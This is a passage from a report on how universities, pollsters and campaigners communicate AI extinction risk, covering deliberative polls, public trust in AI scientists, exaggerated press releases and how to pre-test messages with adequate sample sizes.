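Organisers usually also decide which options people vote on. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises deliberative polls for restricting people to a list fixed in advance. The Swiss assembly avoided this by letting participants write their own proposals, but open proposals are harder to compare before and after deliberation. The paper also points out that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it were better informed, not what it thinks now. A politician who follows a panel's advice may therefore find that most voters, who didn't take part, disagree.

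Panels are also expensive. The British think tank Demos is running a €1 million trial of online deliberation with two local councils. Its paper *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 residents of Camden in London answered an opening question about social care, but only 41 took part in the first detailed discussions. The €1 million pays for much more than those 41 people, so it isn't the price of one panel, but it gives an idea of the scale of spending.

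AI could reduce the cost of public deliberation by moderating discussions, as it already does on Stanford's online platform. But in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), telling people that AI would help run a discussion made them less willing to join and lowered their expectations of its quality. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested replacing citizens with AI agents built from the records of participants in a South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

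### Understanding, calibration and lasting effect

People are well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction this way, but researchers can check whether people's confidence matches how much they know and whether they can say how much experts disagree.

| Method | Understanding | Calibration | Lasting effect |
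|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture with discussion | Not measured at Harvard | Doubtful, since newcomers gained the most confidence | Unknown |
| Consensus message | One fact and no reasons | Good only if the message reports disagreement accurately | Untested for AI extinction |
| Deliberation | Some gains on AI, fewer on technical points | Promising, since people hear competing experts, but untested for extinction | Policy views largely reverted within ten months; voting differences lasted a year |

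When Fishkin's group surveyed the America in One Room participants again in July 2020, their policy views had moved considerably back towards where they began, and the long-term effect seemed to disappear when compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that people's views soon after deliberating can still serve as a recommendation, and that some reversion is to be expected once memories fade and people return to their usual company and media. That reply works for a government seeking advice, but the reversion is still a problem for a communicator who wants people to go on understanding AI.

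In voting intentions a year later, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and by 28.2 points among people who had deliberated. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement and say that the parties' positions could easily be reversed in a different election. Even so, Republican politicians would have good reason to be wary of the next invitation. Organisers of a panel on AI should decide beforehand how they will respond if it brings the parties closer on policy but helps one of them at the polls.

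Of the three, deliberation seems most likely to improve understanding, but it reaches very few people. An organizer with a lecture hall but no budget can still use parts of it by inviting two speakers who disagree, letting the audience discuss in small groups before asking questions, and emailing everyone three months later to ask whether their views have changed.

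## What universities can do and where they go wrong

A university can survey people about AI without trying to sell a product or collect signatures, and it can invite both alarmed and sceptical researchers to speak at the same event. This gives it an advantage over the companies and campaign groups behind much of the public argument, provided that people believe academics.

### Whether people believe academics

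Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Between November 2023 and February 2025, national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults rated three groups of scientists on 13 qualities. The table shows six of these qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is more favourable.

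| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Don't feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |

On average, respondents rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. They thought AI scientists were fairly competent, and hardly more arrogant or careless than scientists in general, but they doubted the scientists' values and worried about where the work would lead. A speaker who begins with her degrees and prizes is therefore defending her competence, which most of her audience doesn't doubt.

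Views of AI scientists also depended less on politics. Liberals and conservatives differed on the combined score by 1.32 points for climate scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general, but only 0.28 for AI scientists, down from 0.48 a year earlier. Walter concluded that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet" (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*). He was right to add "at least not yet", because the newest data came from February 2025, before the parties diverged in their distrust of AI companies.

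*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 69 per cent of 2,000 American adults surveyed in autumn 2025 would most trust AI researchers at universities or non-profits, or international bodies, for guidance on AI safety. The figure combines all three groups, so it doesn't show how many people would choose university researchers. The institute is also an interested party, because it is a non-profit that works on AI and it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

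Bryson Gillette's full polling report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts university researchers among the most trusted sources, but one person in five trusted nobody. That share was 29 per cent among conservatives and 30 per cent among people very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so some of the most worried people may be the hardest for any expert to reach. People who knew little about what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

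*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Among Republicans, Democrats and independents alike, between 84 and 87 per cent considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. But the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, though the report doesn't give the size of the difference. A professor may therefore lose some listeners because of her profession, even when they agree with her about the risk.

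These results are compatible, because "AI scientist" and "university researcher" probably make people think of different jobs. "AI scientist" may suggest someone who builds chatbots for OpenAI, which would explain the low score on unintended consequences. "University researcher" refers to an employer that isn't in that business. The questions also differed. Someone who would rate university researchers 3 out of 5 and company executives 2 doesn't trust either much, but she will pick the researchers when asked whom she trusts most. None of these surveys tested both labels on the same people. Until one does, a speaker would be wise to say early where she works, who pays for her research and whether she helps to build AI.

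### Producing surveys and assessments

A university polling institute can ask the same question for years, while a campaign often needs only one striking result. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated some questions from its April 2025 poll on AI. The share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic had risen from 37 to 51 per cent, and the share who volunteered that they had never used AI had fallen from 33 to 27 per cent. These changes are easier to interpret than differences between two firms' polls because the same institute asked both times.

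Survey reports also need checking, as the Wisconsin report shows. Its summary states that 84.2 per cent of Republicans and 74.1 per cent of Democrats consider AI at least somewhat beneficial for society, but its table gives 75.6 and 75.5 per cent. The 84.2 figure is the share of Republicans who considered AI at least somewhat risky, so somebody apparently copied it into the wrong sentence. A journalist who read only the summary could report a ten-point gap between the parties that doesn't exist. A second person should recalculate every number in a summary from the tables before publication.

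University researchers can have a view of the debate before they write their survey questions. O'Donovan and colleagues open their paper on AI researchers' worries by describing a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" that highlights extreme promises and threats. It was fair to ask whether researchers shared those priorities, but readers may wonder whether the team's view of the debate influenced its choice of an open question, which few researchers answered by mentioning extinction. Critics similarly suspected that AI Impacts' views had influenced its survey, whose questions about probability made extinction look more prominent. The two teams could answer both suspicions by writing one questionnaire together and agreeing beforehand what each result would mean.

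### Hosting balanced events

Elon University in North Carolina presented its own poll at a September conference it co-hosted. In the university's *Poll*, Americans expected AI to do more harm than good over the next decade to each of 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence. Starting with a survey gives an audience firmer evidence than anecdotes to discuss. But it also lets the host choose the first fact everyone hears, and a speaker who is hopeful about AI starts at a disadvantage after a list of 12 expected harms.

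The host's choice of speakers matters even more, as the Harvard evening with a single advocate suggests. If a university invites two speakers who disagree, both should approve how the poster describes the subject. If one thinks the title "Will AI kill us all?" prejudges the matter, the organisers should choose another.

Events can also fail because of what scientists assume about their audience. *Safe and Sound?*, an interview study of biotechnology researchers, found that they imagined the public as more focused on risk than they themselves were. They put this down to a lack of knowledge and to particular groups monopolising public attention. AI researchers may think differently, but they could easily make the same assumption. Suppose a woman asks who would pay if an AI agent broke into her employer's computers, and the professor explains how neural networks learn. His answer may be accurate,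 but it doesn't address her question about liability. Organisers could collect questions before the lecture and pass them on, so the speakers know what people want to find out.

### Briefing legislators

The six academics who spoke for Colorado's facial recognition bill in 2022 had an easy case because no large industry opposed the bill. If they had supported one side in the previous year's party-line fight over insurance, Republicans might reasonably have seen them as part of the Democratic coalition.

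A legislator usually wants to know how serious a danger is and what to do about it. Academic expertise can help with the first question, but the second also depends on values and on who would be worse off. A university could therefore send both parties' staff the same short paper, giving the range of expert estimates, the main reasons experts disagree and the likely effects of several policies. The paper needn't recommend one. An academic who supports a particular bill can still testify for it if she makes clear that she speaks for herself.

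Academics lose influence when they treat everything as urgent. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues that much of the academic literature on AI ethics treats too many developments as pressing moral problems. It compares this to a case the philosopher James Rachels discussed in 1991. Several ethicists had condemned a couple for conceiving a child to obtain bone marrow for their dying daughter, a practice that is now rather uncontroversial. One such case doesn't show that ethicists are usually wrong, since people readily remember the condemnations that later looked foolish. But a legislator who hears ten urgent warnings a year from the same campus can't easily tell which concerns a possible catastrophe. A briefing on extinction should compare the danger with the others the university has raised.

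Nobody seems to have measured whether briefings of this kind improve legislators' understanding of AI risk.

### Two headlines about distraction

In April 2024, the University of Washington announced a paper by a group of ethicists under the headline "Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today". A year later, the University of Zurich announced the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi under the headline "Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios". Hoes and Gilardi had tested the distraction hypothesis and found no consistent support for it, but anyone who saw only the two headlines would think they had confirmed it.

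The Washington headline does reflect a claim in the paper. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats. But they make an ethical argument about who leads the debate, whose interests it serves and what it leaves out, and they report no experiment on attention. The headline presented their argument as fact. A line below it mentions "academic ethicists", but people who see only the headline on a phone will miss that.

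The headline also leaves out the paper's concluding proposal to take existential risk "seriously alongside other urgent ethics concerns". Like the press office, the ethicists left this out of *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post about the paper, where they wrote that the remedy is "not to direct our gaze to the distant future" but to work with people whom AI leaves behind. A journalist who read the post would have found it more dismissive of existential risk than the paper's abstract.

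The release also changed how a statistic was presented. The paper cites Stanford's 2023 AI Index for the claim that authors from industry produced 71 per cent more publications on AI ethics than academics "year over year" between 2014 and 2022. It is hard to tell whether this describes how fast industry's output grew or how much larger it was than the academics'. The release dropped "year over year" and so claimed simply that industry published 71 per cent more. Somebody should have checked the Stanford report before repeating the figure.

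The headline of Zurich's press release reported that participants worried more about present harms than about extinction. This was a defensible account of one result, which the paper's abstract lists first. But the team had designed the experiments to test distraction, and the paper's title, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, gives the answer. The release doesn't mention that finding until well into the text. Press officers may find a result of "no effect" hard to promote, but this one contradicted a popular belief and was surely the more interesting news.

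The words "more alarming" are also ambiguous. They describe how participants felt, but a reader could easily take them as the Zurich scientists' own judgment of which danger is greater, which the experiments couldn't establish. The release begins by describing what "most people" think, though all the participants were in the United States or Britain.

More accurate headlines would not have been much longer. Washington could have written "Ethicists argue that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms", and Zurich "Warnings of AI catastrophe don't make people worry less about present harms, experiments suggest". Readers who saw both would understand that one group had made a claim and another had tested a version of it.

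The claim may still be true of institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the Zurich result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide documented harms. A careful press officer would have asked the ethicists whose attention they meant.

### Exaggeration and how to reduce it

Research on health news suggests that wording in press releases often reappears in newspapers. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

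| Type of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it after such a release | News stories that contained it after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice more direct than the article's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about humans from research on animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Hype can come from scientists as well as from journalists and press officers. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility for exaggerated press releases on scientists, because scientists help to draft most releases and approve them. Their study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. A tempting result in a journal article might lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently.

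Press officers may exaggerate because they think it wins coverage. The study found no statistically significant advantage, but in all three categories exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to make the news. With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to around 20 points. The study alone should not convince a press officer that accurate releases get as much coverage as exaggerated ones.

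A randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), gives better evidence. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases before publication, and the researchers chose at random which changes to suggest for each. For some releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. "Drinking wine increases cancer risk" became "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" if the study had only observed drinkers. For others, they suggested adding a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The rest got both changes, or only a synonym that left the meaning unchanged. The press offices could refuse the changes.

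News headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of cases when the researchers suggested better wording for the press release and in 52 per cent when they did not. Most of the gain came from releases that got both changes; headlines matched the evidence for 62 per cent of these. Fifty-five per cent of releases made the news either way, so there was no sign that careful wording put journalists off.

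The effect was small partly because the press offices had already improved. In releases about observational studies, 70 per cent of headlines were suitably cautious without any suggestion, compared with 76 per cent with one. The contrast was much larger when Adams and colleagues compared releases by their final wording instead of by random group. Twenty per cent of news stories commented on cause and effect if the release did, and under 1 per cent if it didn't. But this comparison has the same weakness as the 2014 study, because press offices that accept a caveat may differ in other ways.

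Publicity may have helped reduce overstatement in press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the share of relevant releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28 per cent in 2014 to 13 per cent in 2015, after the widely reported 2014 paper. The samples were small enough that the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the researchers acknowledge that something else might explain the fall.

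None of this research covered AI, and its method would probably not have flagged either headline about distraction, because Washington's claim was already in the journal article and Zurich's headline accurately reported one of the article's results. A press office writing about AI risk should therefore also check that the kind of research done supports the headline's verb, since "distracts," unlike "argue," needs support from an experiment. It should also check that the headline answers the question the researchers set out to answer.

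### Who pays academics, and what they believe

Jecker and colleagues describe a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest tends to bias a person's judgement on a matter she is supposed to decide. That interest may be money, a friendship or a political cause, and the person need not be dishonest. They apply this to technology companies, and in the Washington release Jecker says that the companies' leaders should not lead public debates on ethics.

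The same release then praises a partnership between the University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba in Japan, with investment from Amazon, Nvidia and other companies. A university can accept a company's money and still object to that company leading the debate. But under the ethicists' own definition, the University of Washington also has a secondary interest, and the release would have been more convincing if it had acknowledged that.

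Companies also hire researchers away from universities. An article on Wonkhe, a British website about higher education, argues that AI experts who move into industry lose the freedom to choose their research, because companies favour projects with short- or medium-term returns. Universities offer more freedom but can't match the money. If this continues, fewer people who understand the newest systems will be free to speak about them without an employer's approval.

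Academics and company employees sometimes write together. Richards and colleagues, who argued that talk of extinction may distract from present harms, included professors in Montreal and a vice-president of Google. The essay lists their jobs, so readers can take them into account, but a newspaper that summarised it as "university researchers say" would leave that information out. Even readers who know about a company tie may not know which way to adjust for it, because some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful, and others suspect them of playing it down to avoid regulation.

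Money from people who fear extinction raises the same difficulty. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to start research on existential risk from AI, and critics have questioned AI Impacts' links with effective altruism. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that elite American universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The philosopher Huw Price replied to such criticism in *Big bang, low bar*, where he asks why people shouldn't care about short-term and long-term risks together. It is a good question, but Price has a stake in the answer, as he was academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers at such a centre have a professional reason to emphasise existential risk, and researchers at a centre for algorithmic fairness have a similar reason to emphasise their own subject, which competes with it for attention and grants.

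Disclosing their funding may hurt academics less than they fear. In the Wisconsin survey, 52 per cent of Americans supported industry funding for AI research, more than the 47 per cent who supported federal funding. But people who approve of the funding may still doubt the results, so a university has to show that funders don't decide them. It can publish its contracts, choose speakers and headlines without funders' involvement, and promise to release a study whatever it finds. For a public event on extinction, it could invite speakers whose funding comes from different sides.

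### Whether a university should take a position

Institutional neutrality is the principle that a university as a body should not take sides in public controversies, so that its members are free to take any side. A university that follows it would not declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI is a global priority, or that talk of extinction is a distraction, but any of its professors could say either.

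Neutrality makes sense on a question where a university's own experts disagree. An official statement would make some of them look like dissenters without informing the public about the evidence. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, communicating about a disputed risk affects what people think of scientists' politics and credibility. A researcher who warns of extinction mainly affects how people see her, but a president who does so in the university's name may affect how they see the whole faculty, including colleagues who had no part in the statement, such as those running a survey meant to be impartial.

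The main argument against neutrality is that silence can mislead people. Many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but if their university never mentions it, people may conclude there is nothing to worry about. The university can correct that impression without adopting a position by publishing what its researchers think and how much they disagree.

Universities also have to apply the principle to their own promotion of AI. Cambridge says the mission of ai@cam, its flagship AI programme, is "to drive a new wave of AI innovation" that serves science, citizens and society. That is a respectable aim, but a university that officially promotes AI and says nothing officially about its dangers isn't neutral. Press releases deserve the same scrutiny because they go out under the university's name. When Washington's headline presented one side of the distraction dispute as fact, the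 university in effect took a position, probably without anyone deciding that it should.

A university itself has to decide which AI experiments its laboratories may run, how to contain AI agents during tests and whether to accept a company's contract. It can't be neutral about these decisions, and it should explain its reasons publicly.

### Universities as a bridge

In *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI*, Lawrence and Montgomery, who run ai@cam, argue that universities can connect the people who develop AI with those who will use it or be affected by it. They cite Horizon as a warning. This faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of British sub-postmasters. They argue that such projects fail because developers don't understand local needs, users have no effective way to report problems, and managers impose one rigid system everywhere.

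Lawrence and Montgomery's alternative starts with the people who do the work. In Cambridgeshire, planners and university researchers are developing an AI tool to analyse public responses to planning consultations, which could cut the staff time needed from more than a year to two months. During the Covid pandemic, researchers and the National Health Service in the east of England built models that helped hospital leaders decide where to send resources. Lawrence and Montgomery think universities can bring such groups together because they are "neutral conveners".

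There is little direct evidence that universities improve how the public understands AI risk. The examples show only that academics can work well with public services. The studies of press releases examined health news, the Harvard survey covered one evening, and none of the surveys on trust tested whether a university's name changes how people react to a warning.

The word "neutral" is also open to dispute. Lawrence is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, a post named after one of the companies building the most advanced AI, and his programme exists to promote innovation. That needn't worry a planning department that wants help with its paperwork, since the department and the university both want the tool to work. But in a debate about extinction, some participants think nobody should build the technology at all. A university that wants to act as a bridge in that debate would have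 to give them a fair hearing, even when they ask it to close one of its own laboratories.

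## Testing a message before release

Most of the advice on wording so far comes from research on vaccines, climate change and other subjects, because few people have run equivalent experiments on AI. Communicators can partly make up for this gap by testing their text on a sample of readers before publishing it. The steps are to state the aim, write rival versions and a control text, register a plan, draw the sample, measure the effects, and decide by a rule chosen beforehand.

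### From the aim to the sample

Suppose a charity is preparing a leaflet about a survey of AI researchers' views on human extinction. It could aim for three results: readers can repeat the survey's finding correctly, they don't come away believing that extinction is certain, and supporters of different parties don't move further apart on AI laws. These are better aims than "raising awareness" because a test could show that the leaflet fails on any of them, whereas almost any result could count as raising awareness.

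The versions being tested should differ in only one respect. Version A might report the survey, for example, and version B might add a paragraph on making companies report dangerous incidents. Engagious changed several parts of its script between its two rounds of focus groups, so the results do not show which change helped. In the first round, the script supported the claim of catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, it described the break-in at Hugging Face instead, and people found catastrophe much more plausible. But the firm had also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and had acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction.

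The control group should read a text of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as how cities name their streets. In the 2024 experiment with news articles, the control group read nothing, so only the other groups lost impatient readers. It is also useful to have another group read a deliberately alarming text. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on describing AI in human terms, included a "Doomsday" set of articles to check that a single reading session could change opinions measurably. If even the alarming text changes nothing, a finding of "no effect" for the leaflet is only weak evidence that the leaflet doesn't change opinions.

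The charity should then put its plan on a public registry before anyone answers a question. The plan lists the texts, the questions, the number of people, the reasons for excluding anyone and the main comparison. Anyone who splits a sample in enough ways will eventually find a split that looks significant. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, jokes about a researcher who, disappointed by a p-value of 0.14, splits the participants by their fathers' ages and gets 0.048.

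The plan should also include the decision rule. The charity might publish version B only if:

- at least seven in ten readers recall the survey's finding correctly;
- the share who think extinction more likely than not is at most five points higher than in the control group;
- the share who think nothing can be done is no higher than in the control group;
- the results rule out a widening of the party gap by five points or more.

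These thresholds are judgements, and another charity could reasonably choose different ones. Choosing them early stops the staff from relaxing them for a version they like. If neither version passes, the charity should revise the leaflet and test it on new people.

Random assignment makes the groups similar to one another but not necessarily representative of the public. Many tests recruit from online panels, whose members answer surveys for small payments. Such a sample is usually adequate for comparing two leaflets, but it is weaker evidence of how many Americans hold a view. Bryson Gillette reached 2,000 adults by text message and online panel, described them all as randomly selected and gave a margin of error of 2.2 points. That margin assumes a perfectly random sample, so it doesn't allow for the possibility that people who join panels or answer a stranger's text message think differently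 about AI.

### What to ask

The charity should ask about party before anyone reads the leaflet, because reading it could affect the answer. The other questions come afterwards.

| What to measure | Suggested question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Party | "Do you usually think of yourself as a Democrat, a Republican, an independent or something else?" | The leaflet moves the two parties' supporters further apart |
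| Recall | "What did the text say about the survey?" Most researchers expect extinction / Half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 10 per cent or more / Scientists have calculated a 10 per cent chance / Not sure | Readers choose a stronger claim than the text made |
| Probability | "What do you think is the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power?" | Estimates rise far above the one in the text |
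| Fear | "How worried are you about this?" Five answers, from "not at all" to "extremely" | Worry rises among readers who misremember the claim |
| What can be done | "How much could governments and companies do to reduce this risk?" Nothing / A little / A lot / Not sure | More readers answer "nothing" |
| Support for a policy | "Some people think the law should make AI companies report dangerous incidents. Others think this would burden companies without making anyone safer. Which is closer to your view, or are you not sure?" | The leaflet was only meant to inform, but it moves support sharply |

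Answers to the probability question can be interpreted only by comparing them with the control group's. A reader who says 60 per cent after learning that the median researcher said 10 may have her own reasons. If the control group typically says 60 too, the leaflet didn't cause it. But if the typical answer is 15 in the control group and 50 among the leaflet's readers, the leaflet has raised their estimates far above the figure it cites. The recall question then helps to show whether they misread that figure or understood it and disagreed.

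Small choices in how questions are asked matter. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts polled about 570 people on arguments for AI risk and collected probabilities through a text box, a slider or buttons showing ranges. The charity should choose one format and keep it for every group. AI Impacts also began its question with "If humanity develops very advanced AI technology", so its answers aren't comparable with estimates that don't assume such technology. The charity should also define unfamiliar terms before asking about them. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* first explained that a "global risk" could significantly harm at least one in ten people worldwide, then asked about specific risks.

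The questions themselves can also worry people. Clearer Thinking asked participants about 16 possible AI concerns, then repeated its general question to see whether reading them had changed their answers. The most important questions in a message test should therefore come first.

About four weeks later, the charity should ask everyone the same questions again, including the control group, without showing the texts. This shows how much people remember and whether the leaflet's effects have faded. Some people won't reply, so the first round needs more people than the follow-up. If three in ten drop out, the charity needs about 8,900 people at the start to have a group of 6,250 at follow-up.

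### How many people

Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, calls 80 per cent a frequent benchmark in its guidelines (2021), usually with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. A test that meets this benchmark has a 20 per cent risk of missing a real effect, four times the risk of a false alarm. In a check for polarisation, the risk of a miss should arguably be the smaller of the two, because releasing a message that divides people may do more harm than needlessly rewriting one that doesn't.

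Suppose 50 per cent of the control group supports the reporting law and the leaflet raises this to 55 per cent. The required number of people, *n*, in each group follows in three steps:

1. Each percentage varies by chance, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/*n* in the control group and 0.55 × 0.45/*n* in the leaflet group. The variances add up when we subtract one percentage from the other, so the standard error of the gap (its typical chance error) is √(0.4975/*n*).
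2. A gap is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all tests would miss it. If it is another 0.84 standard errors larger, only 20 per cent will. The true effect therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors.
3. Five points divided by 2.8 is 1.786 points, so √(0.4975/*n*) must equal 0.01786. That gives about 1,560 people per version.

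Suppose the leaflet raises support by five points among Democrats and not at all among Republicans. To detect this difference, the charity has to subtract one party's effect from the other's. That calculation uses four percentages instead of two, each from half as many people, so the variance is four times as large, or about 4 × 0.25/(*n*/2) = 2/*n*. Setting √(2/*n*) equal to 0.01786 gives about 6,270 people per version, and using the exact percentages reduces this to about 6,250. The leaflet and its control therefore need about 12,500 Democrats and Republicans in total. If a third of the sample are independents, each version needs about 9,400 people.

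The statistician Andrew Gelman reached a more discouraging figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction is a difference between two groups' effects, and he assumed it would typically be half as large as the average effect. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people, which turns the fourfold increase already calculated into a sixteenfold one. Under his assumption, a study with 80 per cent power for the average effect has only 10 per cent power for the difference between groups. The few estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times as large as the true difference.

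Many message tests have about 1,000 people. With 500 reading the leaflet and 500 in the control group, the standard error of the difference between the two parties' reactions is 6.3 points. Even if the parties appeared to react identically, the leaflet could be widening the gap between them by 12 points. The test would detect a five-point widening only about one time in eight. A sample of this size is large enough to rank themes roughly, as Trippenbach and colleagues did with 1,063 people, but too small to show that a message doesn't polarise.

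Even a larger sample can't prove that the difference is exactly zero, so the charity's rule requires ruling out a five-point widening instead. With 6,250 people per version, a leaflet that affects both parties equally would pass that part of the rule about 80 per cent of the time.

Few charities can afford 12,500 participants. Asking people about AI before they read the message reduces the number needed, because researchers can then allow for differences that already existed. If the earlier answers explain half the variation in the later ones, the test needs only half as many people. Several organisations could also share one large test of a common message. A charity that can do neither should say that it hasn't checked for polarisation.

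### A trial on the public record

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, was designed to test whether people respond differently to AI when they have their economic or cultural identity in mind. The plan was to ask 600 to 800 people what they expected from AI, then randomly assign them to reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. Everyone would then answer questions about policy and divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI.

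The registry entry names the division of the $100 as the main outcome, so readers would be able to tell if Wang later presented one of the policy questions as the main result. It also gives the smallest effects the trial could detect with 80 per cent power. With 600 people, these are 0.28 standard deviations for a comparison of two groups and, as calculated above, twice that (0.56) for a difference in effect between people with different identities. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, 0.56 standard deviations is 28 percentage points, so the trial could miss quite a large difference in effect.

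People in the trial's baseline group don't reflect on anything, so any difference between them and the other groups could come from reflecting itself rather than from the identity people reflected on. Comparing the economic and cultural groups with each other avoids this problem. Despite the trial's title, the public entry doesn't mention political parties. The sponsor and the analysis plan are available only on request. Wang updated the entry on 6 September, 16 days after the treatments were due to begin. The change may have been trivial, but comparing the two versions would show whether it was.

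The entry still lists the trial as "in development" and contains no results. Data collection was due to end on 1 November, two days before the congressional elections, so even a clear result might partly reflect the campaign.

### How tests mislead

Choosing the version that frightens people most is a tempting mistake, because the best version can depend on the campaigner's aim. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment in which 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles that differed in emotional tone or were in a control group. The fearful article raised people's sense of danger most, but the hopeful one increased support for regulation more. The fearful article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

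Readers' concern is also a poor measure of how well a message informs them. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Stories about one identifiable victim raised concern more than versions that gave statistics. Vivid stories can also make readers overestimate how common such cases are, so a test should ask for their estimates after they read the message.

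Asking people whether a text changed their minds is less reliable still. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, participants (100 people, according to *Effective AI Outreach*) spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risk, and 79 per cent then said they had become more concerned. Participants can easily guess which answer the author hopes for, and few people remember exactly how worried they were beforehand. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes a better approach, with questions before and after. But everyone in that study got the same material, so, like the Harvard survey, it had no control group.

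Asking people only whether they agree with a statement will exaggerate support, because some people agree with almost anything. In an American experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that most people in one randomly chosen group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while most people in another agreed with the opposite statement. A poll showing only that 80 per cent agree with "AI should be safe" doesn't show how many would still agree if the question mentioned a trade-off.

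A researcher who wants to claim that a message affected Democrats and Republicans differently has to test that difference directly. Data Colada warns that researchers often infer a difference because one effect is significant and the other isn't. Suppose a leaflet raises support by six points among Democrats, which is significant, and by four among Republicans, which isn't. These results don't show that the leaflet works only on Democrats. The two effects differ by only two points, and if each party had 800 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to 9 points.

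Finally, a sponsor can mislead people by publishing only its successes. If a campaign runs 20 separate tests of messages that do nothing, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one message will seem to help. That result would look sound if it were published alone. A sponsor can prevent this by registering every test and promising beforehand to publish all the results.

### When effects fade and opponents reply

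In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how a message's effect changes when people also hear the opposing side. They gave people arguments on subjects such as a proposal to limit urban growth. A single strong argument, about protecting open space or about economic costs, moved opinion in the expected direction. When people read strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. An argument's strength, which other people had rated beforehand, mattered more than how often readers saw it.

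In 2010 Chong and Druckman reported experiments in which the competing messages came days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the issue as they read were more likely to keep their first opinion. The effect of a warning published in March may therefore have mostly faded by the time opponents reply in April, even if the campaign's test of it was sound.

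Asking people how compelling they found a message is a poor substitute for measuring what they believe afterwards. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives a small example from AI. People in the first poll were much more likely to lower their estimate of the risk than to raise it, often while saying that they found the argument for it fairly compelling. AI Impacts was puzzled at first, but now thinks that people were responding to the counterarguments printed below each argument.

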